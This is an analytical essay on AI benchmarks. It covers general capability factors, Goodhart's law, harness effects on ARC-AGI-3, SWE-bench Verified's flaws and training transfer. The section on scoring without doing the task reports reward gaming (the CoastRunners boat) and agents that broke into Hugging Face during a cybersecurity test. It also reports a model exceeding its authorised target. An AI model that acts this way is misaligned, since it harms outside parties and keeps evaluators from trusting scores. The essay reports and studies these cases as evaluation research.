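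Other researchers have found larger shares. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that the common factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people. They also estimated that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variation in models' total scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed existing scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation on each. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, and the second explained 7%.

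These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Krakauer's five benchmarks leave less room for other dimensions than Epoch AI's much larger set. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened existing patterns. In an earlier analysis, Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Still, in most of the studies, models that do well on one popular benchmark usually do well on the others.

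### The second dimension is about agents

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, but it matters for anyone choosing an agent. Its largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (using a computer), and the Factorio Learning Environment. The largest negative ones were on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were at the other end.

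None of those four agent benchmarks is among the dozen that carry 80% of the weight in the first component. The dozen include some agent tests, such as SWE-bench Verified and BALROG, but much of the group is exam questions and maths. This "general capability" may therefore be a better summary of how well a model answers questions than of how well it runs a shop.

Leading models have uneven profiles too. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering and puts them on the same scale as its overall index, the ECI. A maths score of 170 means that the model does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170.

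| Model | Overall | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

A software company that relied on the overall index would choose Astra, although Fable 5.1 scores 3 points higher on software. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so this gap is less than three months of progress and small compared with the difference between generations. It may also be partly noise, since Epoch AI will calculate a domain index from as few as two benchmarks.

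The newest models show a similar split. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads a different composite, the Intelligence Index, and also leads on factual knowledge and physics reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra leads at building interactive 3D scenes and, by 79 to 75, on a test of planning and acting in the physical world.

### Ten abilities, equally weighted

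*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts from a list of ten broad abilities instead of looking for factors in the scores. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a large body of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean that a system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

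GPT-5 gained between 1 and 7 points on each of seven abilities, reaching the maximum of 10 on two of them. It gained nothing on the other three, including one where both models score 0. If a single ability underlay all ten scores, we would expect gains on all ten, unless the tests for those three were too coarse to detect them. GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't show this pattern, since a model scoring 5.7 on every ability would have the same total.

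*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset. It also identifies two limits that matter for agents. Although the scheme covers many areas, it doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, and it leaves out autonomous agency. The list might also be wrong for machines, because psychologists derived it from how abilities vary among people, and a machine with near-perfect arithmetic and no lasting memory doesn't resemble anyone they tested.

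### What could produce the correlation?

A common factor summarises correlations, and a general ability is only one possible cause of them. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

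Time alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose six imaginary models take tests in maths and in web browsing:

| Model | Generation | Maths | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | old | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | old | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | new | 80 | 90 |
| 5 | new | 85 | 85 |
| 6 | new | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between maths and browsing scores is 0.97. Within each generation it is −1, so the better a model is at maths, the worse it is at browsing. An average is fine for tracking progress between the generations, but it doesn't help a buyer choose among models 4, 5 and 6, which all average 85.

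The real data have this problem to some extent. The median rank correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73, but the models tested on METR's tasks range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Epoch AI acknowledges that wide date ranges tend to raise the correlations, and that rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

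Shared training data could have the same effect. If developers train on much the same public text and differ mainly in the amount of text and the size of the model, the larger models will know more chemistry and more law, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law. The choice of benchmarks also contributes. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the similarity of their tests had inflated the common factor. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because they would expect such intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

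The second component slightly supports the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries. Even that isn't conclusive, because training in one industry might help in others.

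A better test would check whether the usual ranking held on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Another option is to change an agent's training and see what else improves. In the earlier experiment with shooting, climbing and dodging games, practice in one kind of game helped little in the others. That result fits the contingent world, though the experiment involved only three kinds of game.

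The answer affects how far anyone can trust a high score. A model that leads on forty benchmarks will probably also do well on a job unlike any of them if we live in the deep world, but in the contingent world it will do so only if its developer has worked on something similar.

### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) starts from the tasks. Its battery, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. Language models follow written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales for the kinds of thinking and knowledge it requires (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). A rating of 0 means the question makes practically no demand of that kind, and 5+ means the demand exceeds the rubric's highest example.

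These ratings don't depend on which models passed, so a common release date or a shared training set can't create them. An evaluator can compare a model's successes with the ratings to build a profile of its abilities. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of a suite. One usually fails when a task's planning demands exceed level 3, and the other when its demands for specialist knowledge exceed that level. A new task is rated 5 for planning and 1 for knowledge. Based on the average, both agents have a 60% chance of solving it, but the profiles strongly favour the second.

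Zhou and colleagues make such predictions systematically with "assessors", separate programs that estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model will answer it correctly. An assessor's accuracy has to be judged against the model's own success rate. If a model solves 80% of the questions, a program that always predicts success is right 80% of the time, so an assessor with 85% accuracy would be a modest improvement. The same accuracy would be impressive for a model that solves half the questions. Predicting results on an entirely new benchmark is also a harder test than predicting results on new questions from a familiar one.

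Applying this to agents would take more work. A text question makes the same demands on every model, but the demands of a long task depend partly on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that orders too much stock in its first week then has to rescue a business that is short of cash, while a more careful agent does not.

### Can any benchmark stand for "general"?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards flexible, general systems. In their view, benchmarks used this way lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure.

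The objection ultimately applies to every finite benchmark, since designers always leave out far more tasks than they include. A strong common factor does not by itself answer the objection, because it comes from the tasks the designers chose.

One reply is that a sample can represent a much larger population, as in an opinion poll. Legg and Veness relied on this when they tested agents on randomly generated programs. But a pollster needs a list of voters to draw from, and nobody has a list of everything people might ask an agent to do.

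Another reply is that tasks are only measuring instruments. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats abilities as constructs that tasks help to measure. A test of planning doesn't have to include every plan, just as a thermometer doesn't have to touch all the air in a room. This is reasonable if different tests of planning agree with one another and predict how well an agent plans elsewhere. It works better for a narrow ability than for "general" ability, where the tests would have to predict performance on an unlimited range of tasks.

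The most defensible claim is only that a score predicts success within a named range of tasks, which an evaluator can check on tasks that weren't used to calculate the score. The ECI might pass such a check for benchmarks like its own, but perhaps not for paid work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee. The top two may still have been the best of the six, so the result doesn't contradict a strong common factor. But nobody could have told from the index alone whether any of the models would meet that standard.

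## How does a benchmark change what developers optimise?

Developers watch the same scores as their customers, and often choose what to work on next based on what would raise those scores. This can change what a score means. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

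Suppose a developer can spend her budget in two ways. General improvements would raise her agent's results by 5 points on a well-known benchmark and by about as much on everything else. Practice on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark would raise its benchmark score by 20 points and other results by 1. She has no reason to choose the practice if nobody pays attention to the benchmark, so a higher score is then good evidence of a better agent. But if customers choose agents by their benchmark scores, she has a reason to choose the practice, and a 20-point gain may be very weak evidence that the agent has improved at anything else.

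A benchmark can misdirect development in several ways. Developers may train an agent on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, or build a skill the agent lacks into the harness. The agent may find a way to score without doing the task. Researchers may also neglect problems that no popular benchmark measures. These effects need different remedies.

### Scoring points without doing the task

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known example. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

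That agent had not been told that the goal was to win a race, but current agents can read their instructions and still look for other ways to score points. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

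OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and ran it on its own models. The result is weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in situations unlike the test.

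### Practising on lookalike tasks

Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make practice useless. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the official test tasks are private, so a model can't simply memorise answers.

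Scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark stayed low for about five years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the benchmark's public training tasks, reached 75.7%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* has since described ARC-AGI-1 as effectively saturated.

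ARC Prize credits much of the rise to real progress in reasoning, but in *ARC-AGI-3* it also suspects that the leading models had trained on tasks resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve grid tasks, keep the solutions that a program can verify, and train on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this could produce millions of examples, none of which has to match a private task exactly. If the private tasks are of the same kinds as the public ones, enough practice leaves little in them that is new.

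One sign of this came from Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and ARC Prize gave the model the bare numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining the code. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had evidently encountered a good deal of ARC material in training. That doesn't prove that Google trained it for the benchmark, since the public tasks are easy to find online, and ARC Prize allows that the exposure may have been incidental. It also isn't clear how much the exposure affected the model's score, since knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

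A much smaller model better shows what practice alone can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network can only transform coloured grids, but it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks with two attempts per task. A language model with the same score may be able to do far more, but the benchmark doesn't measure those other abilities.

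The small network solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, where tasks take more steps of reasoning. Specialised practice helped there too. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks with heavy use of artificially generated training data.

### When the harness supplies the skill

ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with games, which gave harness designers more options. While developing the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without one.

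ARC Prize concludes that a harness built for familiar games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. The result on BP35 supports this, but TR87 isn't among the three listed games either, so its 97.1% suggests that a hand-made strategy can sometimes carry over. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, without any contribution from the model.

Other harnesses contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages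 instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

A coding agent can raise the score further. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a command line, Python and files. In the most elaborate version of his harness, he instructs the model to write a program that simulates the game, simplify the program, and check that it reproduces every observation so far.

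| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official: brief notes only | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's: reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's: a coding agent that simulates the game and checks its program | about 99% |

The model is newer than the public games, so it may have seen them in training, and Rodionov claims only that it has saturated the public set. But this possible exposure applies to all three rows, so it can't easily explain the differences between them.

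Rodionov's main experiment compared four versions of the harness, using two older models at two levels of reasoning effort. Using a better model or more effort often raised the score more than changing the harness did. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the simplest harness finished every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Stronger models may increasingly build the tools that people used to supply.

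Improvements on one benchmark don't yet carry over reliably to others, judging by *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. The study added a general instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a script reminded it of the goal and let it continue. This added between 1.4 and 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, but made only small and mixed differences on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Having the script also restart the game after each loss, which the agent already knew how to do, closed about 34–60% of the remaining gap to a harness made for ARC-AGI-3. The agents with the extra instruction also cost more to run, so part of their improvement may have come from additional computation.

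Banwait argues that the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3 is perception, since a model that receives a frame as 4,096 numbers has to work out which of them form a wall. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of a game with the frames presented in different forms. With raw numbers, it used up 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 once it could also write programs to search for a route.

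ARC Prize disagrees, arguing that the format can't be what holds models back because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on TR87 through the ordinary interface. Neither argument is conclusive. Banwait ran each version only once. In a second test, the model received a briefing on what the objects did, which revealed some of the rules as well as making the scene easier to see. A hand-built harness might succeed because it helps the model interpret the numbers.

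### One model, two scores on the same day

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Official scores come from the semi-private games, which the models see only during official tests. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

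Sol's apparent regained lead over Opus 5 was based on the 38.3% that OpenAI reported on the public games. Sol did better on those games even in the official harness, scoring 13.3% compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games. If OpenAI's settings improved the semi-private score by the same factor, Sol would get about 22%.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses the provider's own features for retaining reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others:

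| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's two headline figures, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large at the same level. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, not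 thirteen.

According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its provider designed for it. OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings its customers use, because every evaluation measures the settings along with the model.

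Chollet has accepted part of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that are available to every customer. Companies would then compete under different settings, which he considers acceptable if evaluators clearly report them and the cost.

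This seems a sensible limit, because retained reasoning gives a model no information about the games, and human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move. The 99.9% is therefore a fair result for Astra as people can use it, while the 62.7% is better for comparison with other companies' models.

Neither result proves that Astra is generally intelligent, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is. The games have fixed goals and fully predictable rules, unlike most of the work people want agents to do.

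### Research follows the points

A benchmark can also affect which problems researchers choose. The first ARC competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The 2024 competition offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams and 47 papers, and the next drew 1,455 teams and 90 papers. Prizes and publicity evidently attracted a lot of effort to ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, though nobody knows what the entrants would otherwise have worked on.

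Some of that effort was of little use elsewhere. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations on grids, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. But work on a narrow target can also produce general methods. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a harness asks the model to reason step by step. OpenAI later developed this idea into o1, a model that reasons without such a harness. ARC Prize expects other good ideas from harness research to become part of models too.

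The choice of tasks also influences which methods researchers consider worth developing. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found on several widely used benchmarks that choosing different tasks could significantly change the relative performance of algorithms. They argue that this may bias the direction of progress.

Suppose method X is good at mazes and method Y at trading. If a suite contains three mazes and one trading game, X has the higher average, and more researchers adopt it. They spend the next year improving X, mostly on mazes, and its lead grows. By then the gap reflects a year of extra work as well as any original advantage. If the suite had contained more trading games, researchers might have spent that year improving Y instead.

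### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Some of the problems in the original SWE-bench were unclear or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check a large sample and released 500 approved problems as SWE-bench Verified. The score on this version became one of the results that AI companies quoted most often when they launched a model.

In February 2026 OpenAI published another audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

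Unfair tests lower scores, familiar problems raise them, and the two faults can interact. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. On these problems, a model that has memorised the project's actual fix will probably pass, while one that writes an equally good fix of its own may fail. A model that solves every other problem scores roughly 84%, so any further gains must come from these problems and may partly reflect better memory.

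The first check missed some of these flawed tests. They matter more once models solve nearly all the fair problems than when models solve only a third of the total, because most failures are real then. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% error rate can't be applied to all 500.

### When targeted training helps elsewhere

Training on one benchmark can also make an agent better at other tasks. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated company that sells computer parts. The agent answers customers' requests using 23 tools and the company's records of orders, products and policies. To decide on a refund, for example, it may have to check the purchase date, the return period and the product's condition.

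Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and the model's reward was the share of criteria that a second language model judged it to have met. GLM 4.6 went through 1,000 training tasks once. Mehta and colleagues then tested it on 150 new tasks from the same company and on several outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, new tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
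| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The improvement on τ²-Bench isn't very surprising, since it also covers customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is better evidence of transfer, because its 108 tasks include grading coursework and managing servers. The model solved 19 of them in all three attempts, up from 10. Its average attempt also became longer, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to more thorough checking.

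These results are promising but come from one training run on one model, and from Surge AI, the company that built the environment. Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's realism and variety, but they didn't train a second copy of the model in a cruder environment, so any practice with tools might have helped as much.

The trained model also rose much further in the rankings on Corecraft than on other benchmarks. On Corecraft, it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.2%). On Toolathlon, it ranked between Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. Although training improved the model on every test reported, a buyer who had seen only the Corecraft results would have greatly overestimated it.

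### Are single worlds easier to optimise for?

A loophole does the most damage when a benchmark has one environment and one score. Once the CoastRunners agent had found the lagoon where it could score points repeatedly, it could ignore the rest of the game. In a suite of 50 tasks, a loophole in one task would affect only one fiftieth of the average, if the evaluators cap each score. But a suite of that size also has more places for loopholes, and evaluators have less time to check each task.

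Developers can prepare more easily for a benchmark with a single environment, because everything they learn about its rules applies to the whole test. A suite of tasks is harder to prepare for only if the tasks really differ. ARC-AGI-1 had hundreds of tasks, but they all used the same kind of grid, so a single program could generate practice material for all of them. Generating practice material would be much harder for a suite that combined running a vending machine, fixing software bugs and playing NetHack.

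Developers can build a world's rules into a harness made for that world, but they have less room to do so when the harness must work unchanged on many kinds of task. Research effort is harder to spread out, because a popular single world draws researchers towards the skills it requires, and a suite draws them towards the tasks where points are easiest to gain.

Private tasks prevent an agent from memorising answers, but it can still practise on similar tasks. ARC Prize therefore gave ARC-AGI-3's private games different mechanics from the public ones. An agent that does well on the public games can then do much worse on the private ones. Banwait's agent scored about 60% on the public games in a single pass but only 16.53 on the hidden games of the Kaggle competition, although the two scores are calculated differently. According to ARC Prize, another prizewinner said the public games were a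 poor guide to the hidden leaderboard.

Private tasks also become less secret with use, because evaluators have to send them to the companies whose models they test. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires those companies not to retain the data, but accepts that some may leak over time. The foundation checks for leaks by watching whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows. To interpret that gap, it has to know which set is harder. The March paper describes the public games as easier, while the current policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

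New tasks help when old ones have leaked or their format has become familiar. ARC Prize plans a new version about once a year, but Astra passed 60% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark's release. A yearly schedule may therefore be too slow to keep the strongest models from reaching the top of the scale. If the new tasks are too similar to the old ones, existing practice material will cover them too.

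A fixed harness stops companies from gaining an advantage through hidden tailoring, but the GPT-5.6 Sol results show that it can also make a capable model look poor. It doesn't stop developers from training a model beforehand on tasks that resemble the test, or stop an agent from exploiting the scoring rules. Evaluators have to watch what the agent did to catch an exploit like the one in CoastRunners, and then change how the game awards points to fix it.
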